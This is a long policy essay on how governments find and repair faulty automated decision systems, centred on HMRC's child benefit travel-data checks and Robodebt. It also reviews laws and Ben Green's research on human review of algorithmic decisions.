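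Public trust is a third reason, though the evidence for it is weaker. *Accountability and justice* argues that Robodebt made people less willing to engage with government services. This is plausible, since someone who has received a false debt notice may hesitate to claim again. Correcting errors may not restore trust quickly. An agency that announces a mistake may lose some trust in the short term, so its managers may prefer silence. But trust can be misplaced, as it was in Horizon's accounts, and an agency that keeps it by hiding errors leaves people unable to tell when they should check its results.

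### Finality, cost and volume

There are strong reasons not to reopen every old case. People need to be able to rely on a decision once it is made, and a family that received a benefit three years ago should not have to worry that the office will recalculate it. Courts also set time limits on appeals because evidence disappears and memories fade.

The case for finality is much weaker when a hidden fault caused the error. A time limit is fair if the person had a real chance to object, but a job seeker could not have objected in 2022 to a missing step in software that the department itself did not notice until 2023. Governments also apply finality selectively. Under Robodebt, the Australian government reopened payments more than five years old to demand money back. It would be fairer to let an agency correct its own mistakes in a person's favour for longer than it could reopen a case against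 them.

The objection about cost holds for some errors. If it takes an hour of staff time to find and repay a few dollars, the money spent on that hour may do more good elsewhere. But when the same fault affects many people, one investigation can identify all of them, and the cost per person falls as the number rises. A sum that is small for the state can also be large for the recipient. In the Australian case, the average repayment of A$1,445 was roughly what a job seeker would live on for four weeks.

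Leaving an error uncorrected can cost far more than fixing it. By 30 September 2026 the British government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 Horizon claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. That is over £120,000 each on average, on top of what the Post Office spent in court. Horizon is an extreme case of how much a fault can cost when an organisation defends it for two decades, and it does not prove that correcting errors always saves money.

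The hardest objection to answer is the volume of cases. If patients appealed all 3.2 million Medicare Advantage denials, the insurers could not reconsider each one carefully. Part of the answer is to correct cases in bulk. When the Australian government cut all averaged debts to zero, nobody had to appeal, and officials did not have to work out several hundred thousand people's real earnings. This presumably also cancelled some debts from genuine overpayments, which seems fair, since the government had no lawful evidence to show which debts those were.

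Bulk correction works less well when the right result depends on individual facts. A program can't be used to determine whether an official would have spared a particular job seeker, although 985 decisions are few enough for people to examine one by one. The Post Office schemes had to compensate thousands of people whose losses ranged from a few hundred pounds to a home, a marriage or years of freedom. Eligible subpostmasters could accept a fixed £75,000 without a detailed assessment, which was quicker but left some with too little. From November 2026, those who believe they settled for too little can ask an independent assessor to review their case, and Lloyd reports that they will have to explain in writing why the figure undervalued their claim. Other subpostmasters waited for a full assessment, and some died before any money arrived.

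## How an organisation finds, stops and repairs a faulty system

The Post Office defended Horizon for two decades. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, stopped opening faulty child benefit checks about three months after expanding them, but by then it had suspended payments to 23,794 families, most of them eligible. A reviewer who corrects one family's case does not help the others, so somebody has to monitor the whole system. Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, argues that agencies should rely more on such institutional oversight than on individual reviewers, but institutional oversight can also fail at every step.

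| Step | Who acts | On what information | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | The team that designed the system | Results of a limited number of real cases | The full system differs from the one tested |
| Approval of changes | A senior person who answers for harm as well as savings | The likely effect on the people concerned | Staff make the change and tell nobody |
| Monitoring | Managers | Results, calls and complaints | They measure only the fraud they find |
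| Pause | Anyone with the power to stop new cases | A limit fixed in advance | New cases continue while managers investigate |
| Diagnosis | Analysts and outside experts | Case records, broken down by group | The records do not show which step went wrong |
| Look-back | The organisation or an independent body | Records of past cases | Only people who complain receive anything |
| Restart | The person who approves changes | Results of small batches | Volume rises before the results are in |

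### Travel records and the pilot

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, and may have no contact with a family between its first claim for a baby and the child's sixteenth birthday. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, and some who move abroad don't report it. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find them.

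HMRC sends claimants' names, dates of birth, National Insurance numbers and addresses to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office checks these against its travel data and returns the details of claimants who seem to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The data come mainly from passenger details that airlines submit before departure, so a person who cancels at the last minute still appears to have left. At first the comparison covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned. The Home Office advised HMRC that the data could not establish where a person lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

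The law that allowed the departments to share data required a pilot. Between March and December 2024, HMRC tried the method on a random sample of 200,000 claimants, which produced 4,262 matches. HMRC removed 79 of these for reasons such as the claimant's death. Experienced staff then searched Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax, for signs that the remaining claimants still had jobs in the UK. This check removed another 527 people before HMRC contacted them.

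HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, suspended their payments at once and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It found 61% of them ineligible. It estimated that the full programme would save £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the minimum of £3 that the government usually expects.

The other 1,411 families (39%) were eligible but lost their payments while they proved it. This harm hardly counted against the pilot, because HMRC's performance figures covered suspected fraud, confirmed fraud and losses prevented. HMRC took the 61% as support for suspending payments immediately.

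### How staff removed a safeguard

HMRC had planned to use employees from its tax credits work for the expansion because they knew how to do compliance checks, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading an employment record takes judgement, since a payment may be a pension or come from an international employer. At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff thought this was too complicated for beginners and moved the employment check from the start of the process to the end.

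The group also replaced a six-page letter with a 14-page one, containing more than 70 questions, for everyone who had travelled to a country in the European Economic Area. HMRC did not test the longer form. HMRC also accidentally extended the travel comparison from 12 months to five years. It noticed only after the expansion had begun, because the share of claimants who matched had stayed about the same. The longer period made HMRC more likely to query payments for a child born after the parent's absence.

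HMRC could have used its pilot to estimate the effect of dropping the employment check. If all 527 people whom the check removed were eligible, then without the check the pilot would have suspended 1,938 eligible families instead of 1,411, an increase of 37%. But HMRC made no formal assessment of the risk, and no senior official was responsible for the whole programme. Staff told the auditors they had felt empowered to decide.

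Change control means rules on who may alter a system after testing. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but its remit did not cover what HMRC did with the matches. In June 2025, a month after the workshop, HMRC asked the board to approve wider use on the basis of the pilot, without mentioning that it was going to run a different process. The board has since introduced an annual check in which organisations declare such changes. An annual check would probably have come too late here, because HMRC suspended payments to all 23,794 families within three months.

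A better rule would let any employee add a safeguard or stop a process, but require a named senior person to approve removing a safeguard. That person should be accountable for wrongly suspending families' payments as well as for the savings. Such a rule would also slow useful changes, so it should apply only to steps that protect people. HMRC could also have waited for the experienced staff, or opened only as many enquiries as the staff it had could check.

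### Warning signs and a late pause

HMRC began in August with 200 to 400 enquiries a week and opened about 2,000 before it sped up in the middle of September. A slow start helps only if the organisation waits for the results before expanding. The figures in a letter from HMRC's chief executive to Parliament's Treasury Committee start in October, when decisions on these cases began (Marks, 2026). HMRC therefore increased the volume before it knew how many of the first 2,000 families were eligible.

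| Week beginning | Enquiries opened | Calls per 100 active enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | 268 | 8 |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 8 |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 13 |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 13 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 13 |
| 27 October | 743 | 16 |

HMRC recognised a problem around the middle of October, when calls were rising and journalists and MPs had started to raise cases. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. The National Audit Office credits HMRC with changing its process within two to four weeks of problems emerging, which is quick compared with Robodebt. But HMRC opened more enquiries in the week of 20 October than in any other week. If it had paused on that Monday, about 5,600 fewer families would have lost their payments, nearly a quarter of the total.

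HMRC told the auditors that complaints had not increased. Its complaint figures were a poor signal because they covered all of child benefit, and the suspended families were only about 0.3% of claimants. Parents whose money has stopped are also likely to phone or send documents first and complain later, if at all. Calls per active enquiry rose while complaints stayed flat, so they were the earlier warning.

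Calls are still only an indirect measure of harm. More direct measures are the share of suspended families who turn out to be eligible and the number of days they go without money. HMRC could not calculate the average time it took to reinstate a payment. Planted test cases would show whether staff catch wrong matches, but not how long real families wait.

HMRC had no targets for claimants' experience, so no figure could trigger a pause by itself. Suppose it had followed the first 200 enquiries until it had decided them all, and had agreed to pause if more than 100 of the families were eligible. If the true share of eligible families was 39%, as in the pilot, the number would exceed 100 by chance less than once in a thousand times. If the share was 59%, roughly what HMRC eventually found, the rule would have led to a pause more than 99 times in a hundred, assuming the first cases were typical.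 This check would have delayed the expansion by perhaps two months.

### Why the pilot and rollout rates are hard to compare

By April 2026 the results stood as follows:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed after an employment check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
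| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The pilot's rate of ineligible claims is 54% here rather than 61% because the auditors included the people whom the employment check removed. The check removed people before an enquiry opened in the pilot but after it opened in the rollout, so comparing enquiries alone would have been misleading.

Even if the two stages' rates were based on the same kind of total, they would be hard to compare because the stages applied different tests. During the rollout, HMRC used a simpler employment check that favoured the claimant and let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. HMRC attributes the lower rate to the phone calls, which would mean that some ineligible people regained the benefit by phone. Mistaken clearances would explain the whole gap only if HMRC had cleared about 3,800 ineligible people, more than a quarter of everyone it cleared. The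 five-year travel comparison may also have produced worse matches. Rechecking a random sample of the people cleared by phone would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

The word "confirmed" is also too strong for some of the ineligible cases. HMRC stopped paying people who did not reply, so the 9,010 presumably include some who were eligible. Between March and July 2026 the number of ineligible claimants fell from 9,600 to 9,300 as HMRC reconsidered cases at claimants' request.

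Early results misled both HMRC and its critics. In mid-November 2025, HMRC told the Cabinet Office that it still expected about 64% of cases to be ineligible, according to an internal document described in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. The same article puts the share of families claiming incorrectly at 4.3% at the end of December. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) reports that HMRC later found it had wrongly included cases it had never opened.

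Timing also distorted the ineligible share of closed cases, because eligible claims generally closed first. Marks gives corrected figures of 8% in December, 41% in February and 39% in July. Such a share means little until nearly all the cases have closed.

### Suspending payments first or asking first

The missing employment check caused only part of the harm. Running it would have spared at most 5,327 of the roughly 14,150 eligible families (38%), the number cleared by the later, more lenient check. The rest would still have lost their payments because HMRC stopped the money before asking any questions, as it had in the pilot. A National Audit Office press release gives the number of eligible claimants suspended without warning as over 8,000, but this seems to leave out the 5,327.

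HMRC had expected eligible families to face only a small administrative burden, and thought this better than asking all claimants to reconfirm their eligibility periodically. That is a good reason to check a few people instead of millions, but not to stop their money before writing to them. HMRC also stressed that staff, not software, suspended the payments. Those staff had neither the employment record nor the family's answer, so they had little chance of spotting a wrong match.

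The cost of waiting a month can be compared with the cost of not waiting. Suspending first is better only if:

ineligible families × a month's payment > eligible families × harm of a month without it

A month's benefit for one child is about £117 at 2026–27 rates, so a month's notice would have cost about £1.1 million in payments to the 9,010 ineligible families. That is less than 2% of the £60 million that HMRC estimates it saved in the first rollout, and equals £75 for each eligible family. Suspending first was worthwhile only if a month without the money, which HMRC later repaid, did an eligible family less than £75 of harm on average. With the pilot's mix of eligible and ineligible families, the limit would have been about £186. Both limits would be lower if HMRC recovered some of the payments made to ineligible families during the notice period.

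Another reason for suspending payments first, according to the internal document that The Detail obtained, is that it prompts claimants to get in touch. It probably does, but so does suspending the payments of those who ignore a first letter, as HMRC does now. Acting before checking makes more sense when delay causes irreversible damage. For example, blocking a suspicious transfer may inconvenience an honest customer for an hour, but the bank may never recover the money if it waits.

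### Finding the cause

Once an organisation has paused, it needs to find out which step failed. In its November document, HMRC maintained that its data exchange with the Home Office was working as expected. This was true only in the narrow sense that the Home Office delivered the matches HMRC had asked for. Those matches were wrong for predictable groups of people. One woman lost her benefit even though she had missed her flight because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate.

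Northern Ireland shows why results should be broken down by group. Residents who flew abroad from Belfast and came home through Dublin crossed the land border, so no airline recorded their return to the UK. According to Marks, 744 of the 826 families investigated there (90%) were eligible. These families made up less than 4% of all cases, so an overall average could hide their results. HMRC now excludes Northern Ireland claimants who travel to Ireland from the checks. It first excluded those travelling elsewhere too, but included them again in April 2026 because their rate of ineligible claims was similar to that in the rest of the UK.

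Poor records made the diagnosis harder. HMRC believed that most families had received the 14-page letter, but could not tell the National Audit Office how many. In *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) acknowledged that HMRC could not fully distinguish families cleared by the employment check from those who had sent evidence. The National Audit Office did not assess the quality of the travel data, so its investigation can't show how many eligible families had never been away for 12 weeks and how many had been but still qualified, for example under an international agreement.

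### Repairing cases without waiting for complaints

In a look-back, an organisation re-examines past cases after someone finds a fault, and repairs the harm to the people affected. HMRC trained its new staff to do the simpler employment check and ran it on all open enquiries. By mid-November it had automatically reinstated 5,327 payments, which it backdated. It gave other claimants four more weeks to reply, apologised to them and set up a dedicated phone team. HMRC had settled 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, which left about 1,000 eligible families waiting into the new year.

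Claimants had to ask for compensation and show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people, or about £63 each. HMRC presented the low total to the auditors as a sign of how claimants had fared, but it is weak evidence. Fewer than one in 250 of the eligible families received anything, and many may not have known they could ask or may not have thought it worth the trouble. Paying £63 to every eligible family would have cost about £0.9 million.

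When HMRC found that it had used wrong State Pension figures in some tax calculations, it decided instead to pay people without requiring a claim, as Australia did with its bulk refunds after Robodebt. Marks (2026) told the Treasury Committee in a September letter that about 3.2 million people would receive a total of around £19.3 million. That is an average of only about £6 each, and few people would have filled in a form for it. The correction goes back only to the 2020–21 tax year, because HMRC cannot reliably identify earlier cases from its data. Anyone affected before then has to ask and produce evidence.

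Automatic repayment works when an organisation has records of what each person lost, but not for harms such as distress, which tax records don't show. In *System failure in govt compensation schemes* (2026), the Public Accounts Committee calls for an independent body to handle these harder claims, because people do not trust compensation run by the organisation that harmed them. In the committee's survey, 76% of respondents found the process of claiming distressing or retraumatising. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, but an organisation that decides compensation for harm it caused has a conflict of interest whatever the exact percentage. An independent body would add little where the organisation only has to repay a sum it can calculate.

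### A restart under limits

HMRC resumed in March 2026 with at most 50 new enquiries a week. It called this phase "hypercare". A separate team checked every case, and staff phoned and texted claimants to find out whether they understood the forms. HMRC also changed the process:

- The employment check came back to the start, and HMRC excluded children born after the parent's absence.
- The travel comparison included ferries and Channel Tunnel trains.
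- Claimants had a month to reply before HMRC suspended anything, and another month before it decided.
- HMRC asked for two kinds of evidence of residence instead of four, and from April accepted it online.

The cap rose to 100 a week in the second half of April. By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries, according to Marks, and it has since ended the special supervision. At a steady 100 a week it would have opened fewer than 2,000, so it must have sped up considerably, but it had closed only about 650 cases. This repeats the mistake of September 2025, when HMRC also opened enquiries faster than it got results from them. The consequences should be milder now that families keep their payments while they answer.

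Marks reports that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. This does not show that the travel matches have improved, because the new process removes people with UK jobs before an enquiry opens, while the 39% was calculated with them included. Without the 5,327 people whom the late employment check cleared, about 49% of the cases in the first rollout were ineligible too. The 650 closed cases may also be unrepresentative because they closed first.

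HMRC had forecast savings of £350 million over five years but now expects less. It proposes to make up some of the difference by searching a longer period of travel history, with safeguards against querying absences that predate the benefit claim. HMRC once extended this period by accident, so it should test the change on a small batch before applying it widely.

### Audits, registers and incident reports

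On the advice of its internal auditors, who reported in December 2025, HMRC set up a group led by directors to supervise child benefit checks and let claimants submit evidence online. Marks says that HMRC will also carry out everything the National Audit Office recommended in June 2026, including measuring claimants' experience alongside fraud. Both audits helped to repair the system, but they came after claimants, journalists and MPs had exposed the fault and HMRC had paused. An audit also relies on the organisation to act on it, and the Australian health department merely noted the Ombudsman's central recommendation on home care.

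The National Audit Office concluded that this experience should not deter HMRC from trying such uses of data. This is reasonable, since the checks found thousands of claims that HMRC would otherwise have gone on paying. However, the £60 million is a gross estimate, and HMRC has not yet worked out what the repairs cost. The estimate equals about £6,300 for each ineligible claimant, more than four years of benefit for one child, so it presumably includes payments that people would have received in future years.

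A public register of algorithms, such as the Dutch one that includes Smart Check, lists the systems that public bodies use, with their purpose, their data and the role of staff. There is little evidence that registers lead to corrections, and Robodebt, Horizon and the HMRC checks all came to light through the people they harmed, the press or the courts. An entry based on HMRC's pilot would have said that HMRC checked employment at the start, which it no longer did. To help in such a case, a register would have to show changes before they take effect.

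In incident reporting, staff tell someone who can change the system about faults and near misses, so the organisation need not wait for a victim to complain. HMRC had arrangements for sharing weekly figures and feedback from compliance teams, according to a second answer from Tomlinson, but it does not routinely publish them, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone reported a problem.

Reporting a fault can lead to a correction, though sometimes slowly. Before Australia paused its unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments, one agency raised a query but dropped it after being reassured, and a later warning from outside lawyers took almost ten months to have an effect. A report is more likely to work if it stays open until somebody outside the team has checked the answer, and if the organisation stops processing new cases when no answer arrives by a deadline.

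An incident report can also help other organisations avoid the same mistake. HMRC has described its experience to the Department for Work and Pensions, which is considering using the same travel data for the benefits it administers.

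## What the law requires of human review, and who answers for errors

HMRC stressed that its staff, not its software, suspended the child benefit payments. This matters legally because many laws restrict only decisions a computer makes alone. An organisation can often satisfy such a law by adding a person to the process, even if that person never corrects anything.

A law can require human review to meet a standard of presence, power or effectiveness. Presence means that a person takes part before a decision takes effect, power means that this person can change the result, and effectiveness means that the review prevents wrong results. An official who signs refusals without reading them is present, and she also has power if she is allowed to reverse them, but her review is hardly effective if she catches only 4% of the wrong flags.

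| Law | What it requires of the person | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | To take part, so that the decision is not "solely" automated | Presence, to which regulators add power |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | To be "meaningfully" involved in the decision | Power, and possibly more |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) | To make the final decision in high-impact cases | Power |
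| SB 947 (California) | To review and corroborate the output before a dismissal | Presence, with some independent evidence |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | To understand the system and be able to override or stop it | Power, with effectiveness as the aim |

None of the five requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors, so an organisation may be able to comply without knowing how many its reviewers miss.

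### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's examples of similarly significant decisions include refusing an online credit application.

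An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides safeguards. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

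The word "solely" weakens Article 22 because, read literally, it would let one click by an employee take a decision outside the article. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities partly closes this gap by requiring a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. Courts have also examined whether human involvement was meaningful. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of Uber drivers who had lost their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their part to be much more than symbolic.

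### A score that is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score and received only general information. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the woman's score to her, because SCHUFA would fall outside Article 22 and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person does not invoke it.

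The ruling makes it harder to avoid the law by splitting a decision between two companies. But the court set no threshold for "strongly". A lender that refuses everyone below a certain score clearly meets the test, but it is unclear whether one that also reads payslips and accepts a third of the low scorers does. The remedy is also awkward, because an agency employee can correct a score but cannot grant the loan.

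By the same reasoning, a flag inside a benefit office might count as the decision if staff almost always follow it, though that goes beyond the facts of the case.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that this would replace a general ban on automated decisions with rules that make them easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, makes a similar complaint.

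The Commission's most practical change would allow automated decisions under the contract exception even where a person could have made them. Under the current wording, a lender can face the argument that it did not need to automate a decision because an employee could have made it. Businesses would gain certainty, but the exception could then cover a large share of online lending and sales.

The change has lost support among EU governments. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that it appeared to have been dropped from their compromise text. The Council, which represents the governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Neither White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* nor Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) mentions Article 22 among the Council's amendments, which suggests that the change stayed out. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training,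 weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its position in February. The two institutions will then negotiate, so the proposal could still return. Until they agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened the rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with four new articles, in force since February 2026. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions as long as they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data are still more tightly restricted.

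The Act also defines "solely", the word that causes difficulty in Article 22. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge whether human involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone.

HMRC's staff suspended payments without seeing the family's employment record or hearing from the parents. A court applying this test could reasonably doubt that their involvement was meaningful. The Act leaves much of the detail to ministers, who can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. They could require that reviewers have access to the file and enough time to read it, or they could declare a brief check sufficient.

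The British approach gives people a human review after an automated decision instead of involving a person before it is made. This suits someone who spots a mistake quickly and can wait for a correction, but it is worse for someone who never opens the letter about the decision.

### Canada's four levels of impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments. A department answers a questionnaire about a planned system, and the answers place the system at one of four levels according to its likely effect on people. At the two lower levels, the system may decide alone. At the two higher levels, the directive's 2021 wording requires "specific human intervention points", and a person must make the final decision.

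Matching the requirement to the stakes saves reviewers' time for the cases that matter most. The department must also publish its assessment, give notice, explain decisions and offer a way to challenge them. But the department fills in the questionnaire about its own system, and a person who approves every output still formally makes the final decision. The directive is also an internal government policy, not a statute, so it does not bind companies or provinces.

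### Dismissals by software in California

California's legislature approved a narrower bill, SB 947. It would bar employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. It would be the first such law in an American state.

SB 947 has a second set of rules for employers who "primarily rely" on a system. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) describes these rules as duties of human review, notice and access to data. A person would have to corroborate the system's output, and a worker could ask for the data behind the decision. Corroboration may demand more than review, because it suggests that the manager needs evidence besides the score. If software reports that a driver skipped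 deliveries, for example, the manager might check the customers' receipts.

These duties depend on whether an employer "primarily" relies on a system. A company that lists the software's score as one of five factors may claim that the duties don't apply, even if the score decides nearly every case. The SCHUFA ruling leaves similar uncertainty about the word "strongly".

By 3 September 2026, the California Legislature had passed SB 947 and sent it to Governor Newsom. He had vetoed an earlier version in 2025. That version also covered scheduling, and he considered it overbroad and duplicative, according to JD Supra's *Employer Guide to California's New Workplace Laws Coming in 2026 (and Beyond)*.

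### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Its human oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, including many used for hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. The Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so an averaging formula like Robodebt's would probably fall outside it. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, covers automated processing of any kind.

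Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They have to be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and interpret its output correctly,
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on the output too much, which the Act names as automation bias,
- disregard, override or reverse an output,
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

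The Act's clause on automation bias is unusual, since few laws mention the problem. But awareness of the bias does not remove it, as Skitka and colleagues found when they trained people about it. The Act lets providers choose how to meet the clause. They could show a warning on the screen, or have the software hide its output until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. The second design has better evidence behind it.

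The Act is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, such as live facial recognition. Two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Policing and border control can be exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under national or EU law, although a wrong match can do particular harm there.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list does not mention time, though one could argue that support includes it. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the system appears to present a serious risk, the deployer must stop using it and tell the provider.

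These duties are not yet in force. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits. It was adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The delay gives providers more time to prepare, and the technical standards they need were late. Until then, people assessed by these systems have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

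### Notice, reasons and a chance to contest

A person can contest a decision only if they know about it and can tell what went wrong. The GDPR lets someone subject to an automated decision covered by Article 22 ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice explained this phrase in February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might help, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of one.

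Companies often cite trade secrets when they refuse to explain a decision. The court did not dismiss this concern, but it held that a company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority. Even after this review, the applicant may never see the formula.

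This right has the same weakness as Article 22, because an organisation can deny that its decision was automated. Article 86 of the AI Act partly addresses this by letting people ask a deployer, once the article applies, to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, even if a human made the decision. However, it covers only certain high-risk AI, and only decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

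An explanation also cannot correct an error by itself. If the benefit office tells an applicant that it refused her because of an income of €2,400, she can see that the figure is wrong, but somebody has to read her reply and be able to reverse the refusal. In Australian aged care, a delegate is legally the decision maker but must accept the algorithm's funding level, so even a perfect explanation would not allow the delegate to change it.

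### Green's survey of 41 policies

Laws that rely on human review assume people can do it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) tested this assumption against the research. He collected 41 documents: 23 laws and bills, eight sets of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. He read each to identify its central principle about the human's role.

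| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR, Article 22 |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

Green found the documents by searching for recent legislation and following academic and press references, and he chose the two kinds of risk score because they were controversial. His numbers are therefore better evidence of the range of policies than of how common each approach is. His survey also predates the final AI Act and Britain's reform.

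None of the seven documents in the last row defines "meaningful" precisely. Together, they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information without depending on it.

### Can people do what the policies expect?

Green first objects that people mostly can't perform the required review. Restrictions on solely automated decisions don't cover many of the most disputed systems, because judges and caseworkers already make the final decisions there. Where the restrictions do apply, an agency can avoid them by having someone rubber-stamp the decisions. At least 12 of the laws give people a right to human intervention afterwards, but by then the decision has already harmed them, and they may not know how to ask for it to be reviewed.

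Discretion does not help much if people use it badly. Police officers in London who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and some treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Green also finds little support for the three parts of meaningful input. Most judges can already disagree with a risk score, explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. An algorithm can also distort a reviewer's priorities, even if the reviewer catches every wrong score. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and other participants who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations than they otherwise would have.

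He traces the difficulty to what the British psychologist Bainbridge called the ironies of automation. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to judge when the algorithm is wrong, which is often harder than making the prediction themselves.

### Review as an excuse for bad systems

Green's second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes a faulty system seem safe, so an agency adopts one it would otherwise have rejected. This objection would hold even if some reviewers were competent.

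Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a written list of concerns to accompany the score and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green considers this circular because a score can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences, so it is pointless if it may only support those that judges would have chosen anyway.

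The argument is a little hasty, because a judge can treat a score like a witness's testimony, which sometimes changes the outcome without settling it alone. Appeal courts also routinely uphold a judgment when a possible error made no difference to it. Green's point about the list of concerns is stronger, because a warning that a score may be biased doesn't help a judge work out whether it is biased in a given case.

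Oversight policies also let agencies take credit for an algorithm while avoiding blame for its flaws. Austria's employment service praised its job-seeker ranking algorithm as objective and precise. When critics pointed out the algorithm's limits, the service described it as only a "second opinion" for its advisers.

### Approval before use

Instead of these policies, Green wants institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that it improves human decisions and that any planned review works. Adding a reviewer could not make an algorithm acceptable if it violates basic rights or is untrustworthy. Second, the agency would publish the justification and could use the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval.

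Most of the policies Green surveyed let an agency use an algorithm if it adds a human reviewer, which leaves critics to show that the arrangement fails. His proposal would require the agency to show beforehand that the arrangement works. For example, an office that wanted reviewers to check its fraud flags would have to report what share of wrong flags they caught in a trial using cases where the right answer was already known.

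### Which objections better review can answer

Better-designed review partly answers the first objection. Green says that how far review can improve is an open question, and he mentions that people may rely less on an algorithm if they decide before seeing its output. Planted cases would also give "meaningful" a definition that a regulator could check. A law could require an organisation to measure its reviewers' catch rate and false override rate, publish both, and show that decisions contain fewer errors after review than before.

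Green's claim that people usually override algorithms badly also needs qualifying. The benefit office's reviewers reduce errors if they check only flagged claims, but add errors if they check every claim. His evidence is therefore a better argument against reviewing everything than against reviewing the doubtful cases.

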